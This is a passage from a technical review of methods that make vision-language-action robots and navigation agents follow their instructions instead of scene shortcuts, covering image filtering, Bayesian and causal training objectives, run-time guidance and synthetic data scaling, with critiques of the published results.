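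Filtering accounts for most of the improvement, and depth mainly helps with new objects. With unedited images the policy scored 5%, below the 20% it would score by picking one of the five objects at random, so clutter must also have disrupted the grasp.

Vo and colleagues also tested instructions that named an absent object. When only ketchup was on the table and the instruction asked for mustard, the robot was supposed to leave the ketchup alone. OBEYED-VLA did so in about 95% of trials, compared with at most 40% for π0.5 and 10% to 15% for the other VLAs. None of these cases appeared in training.

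The policy may not use the instruction, even though the whole system clearly responds to it. Every training scene had one object and a bin, so the policy could learn to pick up whatever object was there. This shortcut works after filtering because the named object is the only one left to pick up. If the named object is absent, the filtered image should show only the bin. A test of whether the policy itself learned to use the words would be to give it a filtered image of the ketchup with an instruction to move the mustard.

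### What each method may remove by mistake

| Method | What determines the removal | What a wrong choice does |
|---|---|---|
| Category areas | A fixed list of 42 categories | Hides details such as the colour of a chair |
| Environmental dropout | Chance | Leaves the cue in place or hides a useful landmark |
| Task scrubbing | Task labels on the demonstrations | Weakens useful features that also differ between tasks |
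| DILL | Four chosen families of visual change | Keeps cues outside the families and weakens useful ones inside them |
| OBEYED-VLA | A vision-language model's reading of the instruction | Hides the target or leaves a distractor visible |

Task labels identify which task an image belongs to, but not which differences between tasks are irrelevant. Once an arm starts moving towards the left mat, its position indicates the task as reliably as the background does. Scrubbing task information may therefore also remove some of the policy's information about where the arm is, which could explain some of the drop in success when the usual cue is present.

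Coarse descriptions of a view can omit how far away objects are and how many there are. An agent that is given only the area each object category covers can't easily tell one nearby chair from three distant ones, because both may fill the same amount of the view. It may then struggle with an instruction to stop at the third chair.

Hiding an object in the image doesn't move it out of the arm's way. If a bottle stands between the gripper and the ketchup, the arm still has to avoid it, even though the bottle is irrelevant to the choice of target. Vo and colleagues leave obstacle avoidance to future work. They also report that their system can merge the target with a neighbouring object in dense clutter, or include part of an object that blocks the view. Because the system selects objects in the main view only once per attempt, an early mistake can persist.

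Kim and colleagues point out that the same background pattern may be misleading in one task and relevant in another. No fixed list of things to ignore can be right for both. OBEYED-VLA instead chooses what to hide for each instruction, but the policy can't recover an object that the vision-language model has wrongly hidden.

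## Can training reward only what the instruction adds to the scene?

Hiding part of the image can remove information that the agent needs. Training can instead leave the image intact and change the objective to discount whatever can be predicted from the scene alone. Several VLA methods from 2025 and 2026 do this by splitting the policy into one part that depends only on the scene and another that depends on the instruction. Training the scene-only part first has improved success on unfamiliar instructions in simulation. LangForce trains both parts together and has also raised success rates, but its published loss doesn't seem to reward what it should according to its theory.

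### The scene's part and the instruction's part

Bayes' rule splits the policy as follows:

π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) · p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v)

Suppose a bowl sits between a plate and a stove. In 90% of the demonstrations in this scene, the robot moves the bowl to the plate, and in the other 10% it moves the bowl to the stove. The robot now receives the instruction "put the bowl on the stove".

- The prior, p(a | v), is what a vision-only policy learns. It is 0.9 for moving to the plate and 0.1 for moving to the stove.
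- The likelihood, p(ℓ | a, v), is how well a movement accounts for the instruction. It is 0 for moving to the plate and 1 for moving to the stove.
- The denominator, p(ℓ | v), is how predictable the instruction is from the scene alone, which is 0.1.

The policy therefore moves to the stove with probability 0.1 × 1 / 0.1 = 1, even though the plate is more likely given the scene alone. In the scene shortcut, the likelihood does not depend on the action, so it equals p(ℓ | v) and cancels the denominator. Only the prior remains, and the arm goes to the plate 90% of the time.

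Taking logarithms gives a measure of what the instruction adds, the pointwise mutual information:

log π(a | v, ℓ) − log p(a | v) = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

Suppose 90% of the demonstrations in a scene end at the plate and 10% end at the stove. The pointwise mutual information between action and instruction, given the scene, is 0.15 bits for a plate demonstration and 3.3 bits for a stove demonstration, so an objective based on it favours the unusual task. The average over all demonstrations is I(a; ℓ | v), which is 0.47 bits here. In a scene with only one task, the measure is always zero, so the objective can't replace missing data.

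### Training the scene's part first

Xu and colleagues based BayesVLA on this factorisation. They train a vision-only policy on half of the data and freeze it. They add attention layers that take the instruction as input, and train these layers and the action head on the other half. For the approach to an object, the vision-only part is an existing model, AnyGrasp. It proposes ways to grasp whatever is in view, and the second stage learns to pick one that fits the instruction.

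Xu and colleagues argue that after the first stage, the model can lower the loss further only by using the instruction. That would be true if the first stage had learned everything it could from the image. But the added layers also receive image features and train on new recordings, so they could lower the loss by correcting visual mistakes.

A further step in their analysis is the inequality I(a; ℓ | f(v)) ≤ I(a; ℓ | v), where f(v) denotes the frozen visual features. This inequality does not hold in general. If every scene has its own task, the right side is zero. But if the features no longer identify the scene, the instruction would still be informative about the action, so the left side could be larger.

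Xu and colleagues also measured how well the scene predicts the instruction by training a classifier to guess the instruction from a single frame. The remaining entropy was 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ for LIBERO Object and 0.072 for their own simulated pick-and-place data. The second figure is surprisingly low. Each of those scenes has four objects and a randomly chosen target, so the first frame should leave about 1.39 nats (2 bits) of uncertainty. Later frames may reveal the target, or the classifier may have memorised its training frames.

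On the pick-and-place test, BayesVLA succeeded in 84% of episodes with familiar objects, 56% with unseen objects and 60% with unseen containers. π0.5 scored 48%, 38% and 40%. A policy that ignored the instruction would pick the right object about a quarter of the time, so BayesVLA clearly used its instructions. Its lead over π0.5 is less certain, because π0.5 scored 84%, 70% and 86% on the same benchmark in Xu and colleagues' later work on APT.

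AnyGrasp also accounts for much of BayesVLA's performance. A version that learned the whole movement itself, still trained in two stages, did slightly worse than π0.5 had in the original comparison. Replacing that version's two stages with ordinary training caused another large drop, which is better evidence that the order of training matters.

### Why the starting weights matter

Many VLAs join a pretrained vision-language model to an action expert, a network that generates movements and usually starts from random weights. Xu and colleagues argue that an untrained expert quickly learns to rely on the image, because the image predicts most actions. The expert's gradients then flow back into the vision-language model and damage its language features. One remedy, knowledge insulation, blocks these gradients. This protects the features but does not ensure that the expert uses them.

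APT, short for action expert pretraining, trains the expert before it sees any instructions:

1. Ten layers of the expert learn to predict actions from images, while the vision-language model stays frozen.
2. Ten new layers go between the old ones, and the instruction becomes visible. All twenty layers then train together, so the first ten can still change, unlike the frozen prior in BayesVLA.

The first stage deliberately trains a policy that does what the scene suggests. That policy is already nearly right in scenes that allow only one task, so pretraining should help most in scenes that allow several tasks. In those scenes, the expert can already reach for each object, and most of the remaining error comes from choosing the wrong one.

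An ablation on the pick-and-place benchmark separates the two-stage training from the blocked gradients. All four versions have the same architecture.

| Training | Familiar objects | Unseen objects | Unseen containers | Unseen objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 88% | 56% | 66% | 34% |
| One stage, gradients blocked | 90% | 58% | 40% | 40% |
| Two stages, gradients blocked | 96% | 74% | 90% | 62% |
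| Two stages | 98% | 84% | 92% | 58% |

Two-stage training improved every score, while blocking the gradients had mixed effects. The improvement is good evidence for pretraining the expert, but the first stage lasts 100,000 steps, and if the one-stage versions did not get those extra steps, longer training could explain part of the gain. Xu and colleagues also tried two-stage training on two other common VLA designs, and it improved results in almost all settings.

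APT also did well on LIBERO-PRO. Averaging the four suites gives these success rates:

| Policy | Changed instruction | Moved objects |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1% | 21% |
| LangForce | 21% | 7% |
| APT, gradients blocked | 18% | 20% |
| APT | 28% | 27% |

APT's averages depend heavily on the Spatial suite, where it scored 62% on both tests. On the other three suites it scored between 10% and 24%.

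On a real robot arm, APT succeeded in 61 of 80 pick-and-place trials with unseen objects. π0.5 succeeded in 36 and sometimes grasped the wrong object. APT also did much better when one prompt described two tasks in a row, because π0.5 tended to keep putting objects into the storage box from the first task and never start the second.

### Two branches in LangForce

Lian and colleagues train both parts of the policy at once. LangForce adds 64 learnable tokens, called latent action queries, to the vision-language model. The action head receives only the model's outputs at these tokens. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the position of the queries determines what they can contain:

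- In the vision-only branch, the order is image, queries, instruction. The queries can use the image but not the instruction.
- In the full branch, the order is image, instruction, queries. The queries can use both.

The branches share their weights. With H_vis and H_full as the outputs at the queries in each branch, the total loss is

L = (1 − λ) · L_act(H_full) + λ · L_act(H_vis) − β · L_ratio

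where λ is 0.3 and β is 0.1. L_act is a flow-matching loss, which trains the action head to turn random noise into the demonstrated movement. In the vision-only branch this loss updates the action head but not the vision-language model, to avoid teaching the model visual shortcuts. The last term is the log-likelihood ratio:

L_ratio = log p(ℓ | v, H_vis) − sg[log p(ℓ | v)]

The stop-gradient sg makes training treat the second part as a constant. Otherwise the model could increase the ratio by getting worse at predicting the instruction from the image. At test time only the full branch runs, so the vision-only branch adds no computation.

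The table gives average success on four SimplerEnv tasks.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.2% |
| Baseline, also trained to predict the instruction from the image | 56.9% |
| Action queries alone | 57.5% |
| Both branches, without the ratio term (β = 0) | 61.3% |
| Ratio term, without the vision-only action loss (λ = 0) | 63.3% |
| Full LangForce | 66.5% |

The 11.3-point gain over the baseline is less certain than it looks. Lian and colleagues took their baseline results from other publications, and this baseline's four task scores are all multiples of 1/24. This suggests that the baseline was tested on 24 episodes per task, compared with 480 for LangForce, which would give its average score a margin of error of about nine points. The nine-point gain over action queries alone is more reliable because both versions appear to have been tested on 480 episodes per task.

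SimplerEnv is also a weak test of instruction sensitivity, since each of the four tasks has its own objects. The block task, "Stack green cube on yellow cube", is the only one where the image doesn't show which object goes on which. Success on that task rose from 29.2% to 33.3%, and Lian and colleagues attribute the small size of the gain to the precise control the task requires.

On RoboCasa, LangForce raised the success rate from the baseline's 47.8% to 52.6%, but the gains were not mainly on the tasks where the instruction mattered most. On tasks that start from a plate, LangForce and the baseline both scored 58.5%, while the policy trained without instructions scored 42.0%. On tasks that start from a tray, the policy trained without instructions did better than the baseline (44.8% against 39.2%), and LangForce reached 47.2%. Much of the improvement could therefore come from better perception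 or motor skill.

In real-robot trials, LangForce placed a single block of a familiar colour in the box 25 times out of 30, compared with 21 for the baseline. With a red block, whose colour was absent from the robot's training demonstrations, LangForce succeeded 9 times and the baseline twice. π0.5 succeeded 25 times with the familiar colour and 7 times with red. In a test with four vegetables, LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials and the baseline in 71. These counts don't separate wrong choices from failed grasps.

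### What the ratio term trains

According to the theory, training should reward an action for revealing information about the instruction that the image lacks. But no demonstrated action appears in L_ratio. In its place is H_vis, which the model computes from the image alone. Once the image is known, H_vis can't add any information about the instruction, so for the true distribution

I(ℓ; H_vis | v) = 0 and p(ℓ | v, H_vis) = p(ℓ | v)

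The true ratio is then zero for every example. In the bowl scene, the vision-only queries have the same content whether the instruction names the plate or the stove. Lian and colleagues say that the queries encode the action through the prior, but an action predicted from the image alone is also the same for both instructions.

Since the second part of L_ratio has no gradient, only log p(ℓ | v, H_vis) trains the model. This is in effect a captioning loss, which teaches the model to predict the instruction from the scene and to store whatever helps with that in the queries. Lian and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their equations, assuming the code matches them. They also tested a plain loss for predicting the instruction from the image, which gave the 56.9% in the table, and warned that such a loss can strengthen the visual shortcut.

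Adding the term raised success from 61.3% to 66.5%, so it does seem to help. One possible reason is that the queries learn to register the objects an instruction might mention, which is useful for any task. The term may also preserve the model's language ability. After robot training, the baseline could no longer hold a coherent text conversation, but LangForce could. The plain captioning loss did not preserve this ability quite as well, since the model trained with it sometimes answered general questions with robot commands. Whatever the reason, the higher success rate is not evidence that LangForce rewards what the instruction adds.

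Lian and colleagues support their theory with one direct measurement of how poorly each model predicted the LIBERO Goal instructions from the image alone. The result was 8.51 nats per token for the baseline and 9.47 for LangForce, which they interpret as a sign that LangForce preserves the uncertainty in an ambiguous scene. But Goal has only ten instructions, so a model that assigned them equal probability would score just 2.3 nats for a whole instruction. Both models predicted the text far worse than that, so the higher figure for LangForce doesn't show that it represents the ambiguity better.

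A term that matched the theory would have to predict the instruction from the image and an action produced by the full branch. The full branch's queries couldn't replace that action, because they already have access to the instruction and could simply copy it.

### Amplifying the instruction at run time

*When Vision Overrides Language* applies the same comparison after training. Its method, Counterfactual Action Guidance, predicts an action with the instruction (a_ℓ) and another without it (a_v), then exaggerates the difference:

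a = a_v + ω · (a_ℓ − a_v)

With ω = 1, guidance gives the ordinary policy. If the vision-only prediction is 4 cm to the left, towards the usual object, and the prediction with the instruction is 1 cm to the left, then with ω = 1.5 the arm moves 0.5 cm to the right. When both predictions are bell-shaped distributions of equal width, guidance is equivalent to raising the likelihood p(ℓ | a, v) to the power ω. The vision-only prediction can come from the same VLA with a blank instruction or from a separate model trained without instructions.

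The researchers tested guidance on LIBERO-CF, which has 50 new tasks in LIBERO layouts. Some instructions name background objects or objects absent from fine-tuning, and others require several steps. The benchmark records whether the gripper touches the named object, whether the arm completes the instruction, and whether it completes the layout's usual task instead. Each cell gives the average without guidance, then the average with guidance from a separate vision-only model. OpenVLA-OFT is a 7-billion-parameter VLA.

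| Policy | Touched the named object | Completed the instruction | Completed the usual task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7%, 11.3% | 0.4%, 2.1% | 78.6%, 41.0% |
| π0 | 28.8%, 37.3% | 9.6%, 10.4% | 45.0%, 25.8% |
| π0.5 | 30.8%, 46.3% | 13.2%, 21.7% | 60.9%, 36.2% |

Using a blank instruction with π0.5 improved the results less, to 40.5% for touching the named object and 16.8% for completing the instruction. Guidance mainly stopped the arm from doing the wrong task. In every row of the table, it reduced completion of the usual task by much more than it increased completion of the instruction.

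Guidance doesn't change the VLA's weights, so it can only amplify a response to the instruction that training has already produced. The improvement in π0.5 therefore shows that the policy had learned more about the instructions than its ordinary actions revealed. OpenVLA-OFT had a much weaker response to amplify, and it rarely touched the named object even with ω = 3. Removing the usual object from the scene provides similar evidence. Averaged over the three policies, contact with the named object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and success rose from 20% to 40%.

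Fine-tuning π0.5 to work both with and without instructions, by randomly removing them, reduced contact with the named object from 39.3% to 9.5% on the Spatial tasks, even with guidance. Xu and colleagues had better results in BayesVLA with classifier-free guidance, a related method. It matched their two-stage training on familiar objects (84%) but scored 48% with unseen containers, compared with 60% for two-stage training. Their scenes offered four objects to pick up, which may have made the instruction harder to ignore.

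Residual semantic steering is a related run-time method that subtracts the influence of a vision-only prediction. Attention recalibration instead shifts the model's attention from the image towards the instruction while it runs.

A real-robot experiment compared guidance against additional data. For each scene, π0.5 trained on 20 demonstrations of the usual task and zero, one or two demonstrations of each alternative task. The table gives the total successes across four alternative tasks, with ten trials per task.

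| Demonstrations of each alternative | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Guidance helped on only one of the four tasks when there were no demonstrations of the alternatives. With one demonstration of each alternative, adding guidance helped about as much as adding a second demonstration, and using both gave the best results.

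## What do causal methods add?

Methods that discount what the scene predicts treat the link between scenes and instructions as a statistical pattern, without modeling its cause. Some researchers have instead used the mathematics of cause and effect to model why the two go together. This work helps explain why experiments can reveal what made an expert act, while recorded demonstrations may not. Training methods based on it have raised success rates by a few percentage points in navigation, and by more on one real robot. But their calculations match the theory only loosely, and their main experiments don't test whether agents respond more to a changed instruction.

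### A room type that misleads

A confounder is a common cause of two things, which makes them vary together even if neither affects the other. Suppose a dataset records the written instructions people receive for leaving a room and which way they turn. In kitchens the instruction is usually "Head out" and the usual route turns left. In bedrooms it is usually "Leave the room" and the usual route turns right. The room type is a confounder because it influences both the wording and the route.

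| Room | Instruction | Demonstrations | Left turns | Share turning left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | "Head out" | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| Kitchen | "Leave the room" | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Bedroom | "Head out" | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Bedroom | "Leave the room" | 80 | 24 | 30% |

Within each room, the wording doesn't affect which way people turn. But over the whole dataset, people turned left in 78 of 100 cases after "Head out" and in 42 of 100 after "Leave the room", so a model that saw only the text would learn that "Head out" means left.

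The back-door adjustment formula removes this false effect. With z as the room type, the ordinary and adjusted probabilities are

P(a | ℓ) = Σ P(a | ℓ, z) · P(z | ℓ)

P(a | do(ℓ)) = Σ P(a | ℓ, z) · P(z)

where both sums run over room types. The expression do(ℓ) means that someone sets the instruction without regard to the room, for instance by tossing a coin. "Head out" came from a kitchen 80% of the time, so the ordinary probability of turning left is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. Half of all the demonstrations are in kitchens, so the adjusted probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. It is also 0.6 for "Leave the room", so the wording has no effect.

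This calculation is valid only if z accounts for every common cause of the instruction and the action, and if the instruction doesn't affect z. Each instruction must also occur in each room type. If nobody had written "Leave the room" in a kitchen, we couldn't estimate one of the formula's probabilities from the data.

Even a valid adjustment may not give an agent the right policy, because it measures the average effect of the wording across rooms, and a navigation agent has to act in a particular room. For example, if an agent can see which room it is in and should turn left 90% of the time in a kitchen and 30% of the time in a bedroom, the adjusted figure of 60% is wrong in both.

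### Dictionaries of confounders in GOAT

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-and-Language Navigation via Causal Learning*, built these ideas into a navigation agent called GOAT. It is now mainly of historical interest, but later causal methods use similar components. GOAT represents possible confounders with dictionaries of feature vectors:

- For instructions, a program extracts direction and landmark words, such as "right" and "kitchen", and averages each word's vectors over the training sentences. This gives 74 entries.
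- For images, a vision-language model answers the question "what kind of room is this?" The average image features for each answer give 50 entries.
- For influences that are hard to name, such as decoration style or sentence pattern, the program compresses each training example into a single vector and groups the vectors into 24 clusters.

The word and room dictionaries supply the back-door module. It replaces the sum over probabilities with a sum over features:

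B(x, z) = f₁(x) + Σ wᵢ · f₂(zᵢ)

Here x is the current input, zᵢ is a dictionary entry, and f₁ and f₂ are learned functions. The weight wᵢ is either the entry's frequency in the training data or an attention weight that depends on the input.

Neither choice of weights carries out the adjustment. Frequency weights correspond to P(z), as the formula requires, but they make the second term the same for every input. GOAT passes the result through a linear layer, so adding this constant term has the same effect as changing the layer's bias, which any ordinary layer can learn. Attention weights vary with the input, but they then resemble P(z | x), which the adjustment is supposed to replace.

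The choice of confounders is also doubtful. The model reads the room type from the image, so an image of a kitchen never occurs with the type "bedroom", and the data has no example of the correct action for that combination. The word "right" is also treated as a confounder, but it is part of the instruction and the agent should obey it. When Wang, He and colleagues applied the formula to words in R2R instructions, "stairs" became less closely associated with "up" and "down" and more evenly associated with other directions. They present this as removing bias, but the original association was accurate because stairs do lead up or down.

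### The front-door formula

Back-door adjustment can't handle a confounder that nobody has recorded. Front-door adjustment can, if some observed variable m, the mediator, carries the whole effect of the instruction on the action:

P(a | do(ℓ)) = Σₘ P(m | ℓ) · Σ P(a | m, ℓ′) · P(ℓ′)

The inner sum runs over all instructions ℓ′. The hidden confounder must not affect m except through ℓ.

Suppose half of all instructions mention a fireplace, and the mention affects the route only by making people look for the fireplace. People look for it 90% of the time when the instruction mentions it and 20% of the time when it doesn't. Among people who look, 80% turn left if the instruction mentioned the fireplace and 60% if it didn't. Among those who don't look, the figures are 40% and 20%. The 20-point difference within each group comes from something unrecorded, such as the style of the house.

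Averaged over the two kinds of instruction, looking for the fireplace leads to a left turn 70% of the time, and not looking leads to one 30% of the time. Mentioning the fireplace therefore gives a left turn with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, and omitting it gives one with probability 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38. The true effect is 28 percentage points, smaller than the raw difference of 48 points (76% against 28%).

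In GOAT, the mediator is the set of features that the network's attention selects. Those features can't have mediated the instructions' effect on the recorded routes, because the network was not involved in recording them. In R2R, the instructions had no effect on the routes, since crowdworkers wrote them for paths that already existed. A diagram with an arrow from instruction to action describes what the agent should do when it runs, not how the training data was produced.

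### What GOAT's ablations show

The ablation in R2R's unseen validation buildings gives these results.

| Version | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Neither module | 75.3% | 64.7 |
| Back-door module | 76.4% | 67.1 |
| Front-door module | 76.5% | 66.9 |
| Both | 77.8% | 68.1 |

The gain of 2.5 points from using both modules together is larger than the sampling error and probably real, but it may not come from the causal method. The modules also add layers, attention and information about the training set, which could also explain the gain, and the comparison doesn't include a non-causal module of equal size.

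The different weightings make the causal explanation less likely. The best version used attention weights for words and frequency weights for rooms. Using frequency weights for both, which is closest to the formula, gave 75.2%, lower than the 76.5% for the front-door module alone. Removing the room half of the back-door module lowered success by 1.8 points, more than removing the back-door or front-door treatment of any other input. But this half adds only a constant in the published equations, so the loss may come from the layers removed with it, or from chance.

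The validation scores are also somewhat optimistic, because a new best score on the unseen validation buildings could trigger a dictionary update during training. On the separate test buildings, GOAT succeeded in 74.6% of episodes, against 73% for the best earlier agents in the comparison.

Wang, He and colleagues also report that success varied less between instructions containing different words. This shows that performance was more even, but not that the agent was more sensitive to its instructions, because the researchers did not give it different instructions from the same starting point.

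*CLASH* (2025) applies similar adjustments to navigation in continuous environments, using dictionaries of room types and keywords. Researchers in neighbouring fields acknowledge that their methods depart from the theory. *CausalVAD* (2026), on self-driving cars, notes that the confounder is hidden and high-dimensional, and uses a learnable proxy instead. *Beyond Perceptual Shortcuts* (2026), on video reasoning, calls the exact calculation intractable and uses an adversarial approximation. These substitutes may help in practice, but the formula no longer guarantees that they remove confounding.

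### Mixing two buildings

An older method changes the scene instead of averaging over confounders. In *Counterfactual Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Parvaneh, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2020), the agent trains on blends of two recorded routes. If f and f′ are their image features at step t, the blended features are

f̃ₜ = u ⊙ fₜ + (1 − u) ⊙ f′ₜ

Each element of u lies between 0 and 1, and the same u applies throughout the route. If a feature is 0.8 in the first building and 0.2 in the second, and its element of u is 0.9, the result is 0.74. The instruction and the correct actions still come from the first route.

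The method looks for a small change to the scene that would make the agent choose differently. Requiring the agent's choice to change at every step would be too expensive, so training uses five gradient steps to increase an approximate objective. In simplified form it is

‖u‖ + log q(ℓ | τ̃) − γ · Σ log π(aₜ | f̃ₜ, ℓ)

The first term is larger when the scene changes less. The second is a speaker model's log-probability for the instruction given the blended route τ̃, which should keep the instruction valid. The last term favors blends that make the correct actions less likely. The agent then learns to take the correct actions in both scenes, with five times as much weight on the blended scene as on the original. The cycle-consistent method of Wang, Liang and colleagues instead made the largest scene changes that seemed to leave the instruction valid.

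Parvaneh and colleagues tested agents that are now obsolete, but they included a useful control that blends the routes with random values of u and skips the search. The table gives success rates in R2R's unseen validation buildings.

| Training | No blending | Random blending | Searched blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 42.6% | 45.5% | 46.4% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 44.9% | 48.5% | 49.4% |
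| Synthetic instructions also added | 50.3% | 52.4% | 53.5% |

Random blending produced between two thirds and four fifths of each gain. The search added only about one point, but did so in all three settings. Random blending is a much better control than removing a module because it uses the same network and needs no causal theory.

The method doesn't consistently make agents less dependent on familiar surroundings. With imitation alone, it reduced the gap in success between familiar and unseen buildings from 7.6 points to 2.5, partly because success in familiar buildings fell. With synthetic instructions, it increased the gap from 12.2 points to 14.7.

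In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Counterfactual Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2020), reviewers raised the same doubts. One questioned whether the small advantage over random blending justified the extra complexity, but later accepted that the advantage was probably real. Another wanted evidence that the blends changed the agent's decisions, and without that evidence was not convinced that the method worked "for the advertised reasons".

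The experiments measure only success and path length. Training on blends teaches the agent to keep its action when the scene changes and the instruction stays the same. That may reduce its reliance on scene shortcuts, but it doesn't teach the agent to respond to a changed instruction.

### A VLA with the instruction masked

Recent robot work uses causal language for a different calculation. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CofactVLA*, run a version of π0.5 with the instruction and with the instruction masked, much as in Counterfactual Action Guidance. They split the instructed movement into a part parallel to the vision-only movement and a part at right angles to it, v⊥. The final movement is

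v = v_ℓ + γ · v⊥

where v_ℓ is the instructed movement and γ is 2. Suppose the vision-only policy moves 4 cm left and the instructed one moves 1 cm left and 2 cm forward. The forward part is at right angles, so the result is 1 cm left and 6 cm forward. The leftward part remains, although Zhang, Wu and colleagues describe the method as eradicating visual bias. If the named object lies in exactly the opposite direction to the usual one, v⊥ is zero and nothing changes.

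A second component compares the model's internal features with and without the instruction. It finds directions in which the features vary more when the instruction is masked, treats these as visual bias, and removes 15% of the features' component along them. Some of those directions may hold information the arm needs, such as where objects are. The paper's diagram also places this bias on the path from image to action, which makes it a mediator rather than a confounder, so removing it can remove legitimate effects of the image.

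On LIBERO, the method raised average success from 97.0% to 98.5%. Every suite score in the ablation is a whole percentage, which would be consistent with 100 episodes per suite. If so, the gain is six episodes in 400, which is small enough to be uncertain. Replacing the projection with Counterfactual Action Guidance gave 97.5%, so any advantage of the projection is also uncertain.

The real-robot gains are much larger. Over four tasks with 100 trials each, CofactVLA succeeded in 90.8% of trials, compared with 71.0% for π0.5. In unfamiliar conditions, the rates were 75.8% and 23.5%. In one example, π0.5 failed on an unfamiliar checkered background. These results are good evidence that CofactVLA is more robust to changed surroundings, but not that it is more sensitive to instructions. On LIBERO-Plus's language test, it scored 71.8%, below the 81.0% of one version of OpenVLA-OFT. That comparison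 omits π0.5, so it doesn't show whether the causal components helped or hurt. The main experiments don't measure which object the arm chooses when only the instruction changes.

### What demonstrations can't reveal

A different line of causal research starts from the expert's reasons for acting. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained to imitate the driver can learn to brake when the light is on, even though the light is an effect of braking and not its cause.

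Suppose a driver brakes for a pedestrian during 20 consecutive frames of a 1,000-frame recording, and the brake light lags by one frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the first braking frame and the frame after the last one, so it is 99.8% accurate. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so a car that follows this rule never brakes.

Testing on held-out demonstrations doesn't expose the mistake, because the light is correlated with braking in those demonstrations too. de Haan and colleagues cite a simulated driving experiment in which a policy that also received the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that didn't. When the policy with past positions drove, it had about twice as many collisions as the other (6.5 against 3.4).

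The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes this problem from hidden confounding, because the learner observes everything the expert uses but doesn't know which parts matter. An intervention can show which ones do. For example, if someone switches the light on while the road is clear and the expert doesn't brake, the light isn't the cause of the braking.

de Haan and colleagues turn this into a procedure:

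1. They describe the observation as n separate variables. A mask G marks each one as a possible cause or a distraction.
2. They train one policy on randomly chosen masks, so that it can act under any of them.
3. They query the expert in states where the masks lead to different actions, or run the policy with various masks and compare the rewards.
4. They keep the mask that best explains the expert's answers or earns the highest reward.

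One study added the previous action to the observation as a misleading cue in simple control tasks and Atari games. On the control tasks, running the policy with different masks removed most of the harm within tens of episodes. In Pong and one other game, the policy earned as much reward as one trained without the cue.

The procedure doesn't extend easily to robots with cameras. Thirty variables, as in Pong, allow about a billion masks, so the search has to treat the variables as independent. The variables must also keep causes separate from distractions. With expert queries, mixing the two lowered the reward in one task from −140 to −165. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) avoids the search by assuming that the previous action is the distraction, and doesn't need new interaction with the environment. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded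 Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) varies the starting state instead of querying an expert, but it also tests only two simple control systems.

The scene shortcut has the same structure as the brake light. If every demonstration with a closed drawer is paired with the instruction to open it, we can't tell from the recordings whether the drawer or the instruction determined the action. The intervention is to keep the scene, change the instruction, and record what an expert does. Choosing the instruction at random from the tasks feasible in each scene prevents the scene from influencing which of them the expert receives, so no adjustment formula is needed. Collecting new demonstrations in old scenes comes close to this, whereas synthetic counterfactual labels rely on a model's prediction of what the expert would have done.

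Simulators make such experiments easier to run. *GlanceNav* (2026) saves a navigation agent's memory at its closest approach to the goal. If the agent then strays, *GlanceNav* returns it to that point, has an expert take a few steps, and lets the agent continue. This changes the actions but keeps the instruction, because the aim is to find which decisions caused a failure. Returning to the same point with a different instruction would test whether the instruction affects the route.

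## Does more synthetic data do the job of targeted remedies?

A simulator makes it easy to keep the starting point, choose another destination and have a program compute the route. Doing this millions of times might make special losses unnecessary. On this view, agents neglect their instructions because they have seen too few buildings and too few routes through each one, and ordinary imitation learning will produce grounding once they have seen enough. Navigation research supports this view more strongly than robot research does, partly because programs can compute shortest routes more easily than correct arm movements.

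### From 61 buildings to more than a thousand

The approach began in machine translation as back-translation, in which a model translates text back into the source language to create extra training pairs. In navigation, a speaker model describes new routes in R2R's 61 training buildings. Fried and colleagues trained their Speaker-Follower agent on such data in 2018, and Tan and colleagues did the same in 2019, when they introduced environmental dropout. Their agent succeeded in 52% of episodes in unseen buildings.

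Later projects added more buildings. *A New Path* (2022) labelled routes in Gibson, a collection of scanned interiors, and used them to train an agent called MARVAL. *Scaling Data Generation in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) combined Gibson with a second collection, HM3D, to make ScaleVLN. *Bootstrapping Language-Guided Navigation Learning with Self-Refining Data Flywheel* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced SRDF, a method in which a speaker and a navigator improve each other's training data.

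| Project | Buildings in the generated data | Generated instructions | Success in unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARVAL | 491 | 3.2 million | 65% |
| ScaleVLN | 1,291 | 4.9 million | 81% |
| SRDF | 860 | 20.4 million | 86% |

On R2R's separate test buildings, SRDF succeeded in 85% of episodes and people in 86%. The claim that SRDF surpasses human performance is based on SPL, where it scored 78 and people scored 76. The agent also sees panoramas, while the people saw only one direction at a time.

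The results in the table reflect better agents and image encoders as well as changes in data. A more controlled series from the ScaleVLN experiments uses one agent, DUET, and one image encoder throughout. Each row adds to the data in the row above.

| Training data | Familiar buildings | Unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Human instructions only | 69.8% | 65.3% |
| 1.1 million generated instructions in the same buildings | 76.9% | 72.9% |
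| 2.9 million in 800 HM3D buildings | 79.2% | 76.6% |
| 2.1 million in 491 Gibson buildings | 80.5% | 78.1% |

The largest gain, nearly eight points, came from describing more routes in buildings the agent already had. These versions used generated data only in pretraining. Also using the HM3D data in the final stage of training raised success to 79.1% and left a gap of less than one point between familiar and unseen buildings. Zhang and colleagues had tried to close that gap with coarser image features. When Wang and colleagues also kept the generated routes from the original buildings in the final stage, success fell to 77.1%, probably because the agent overfitted to those buildings.

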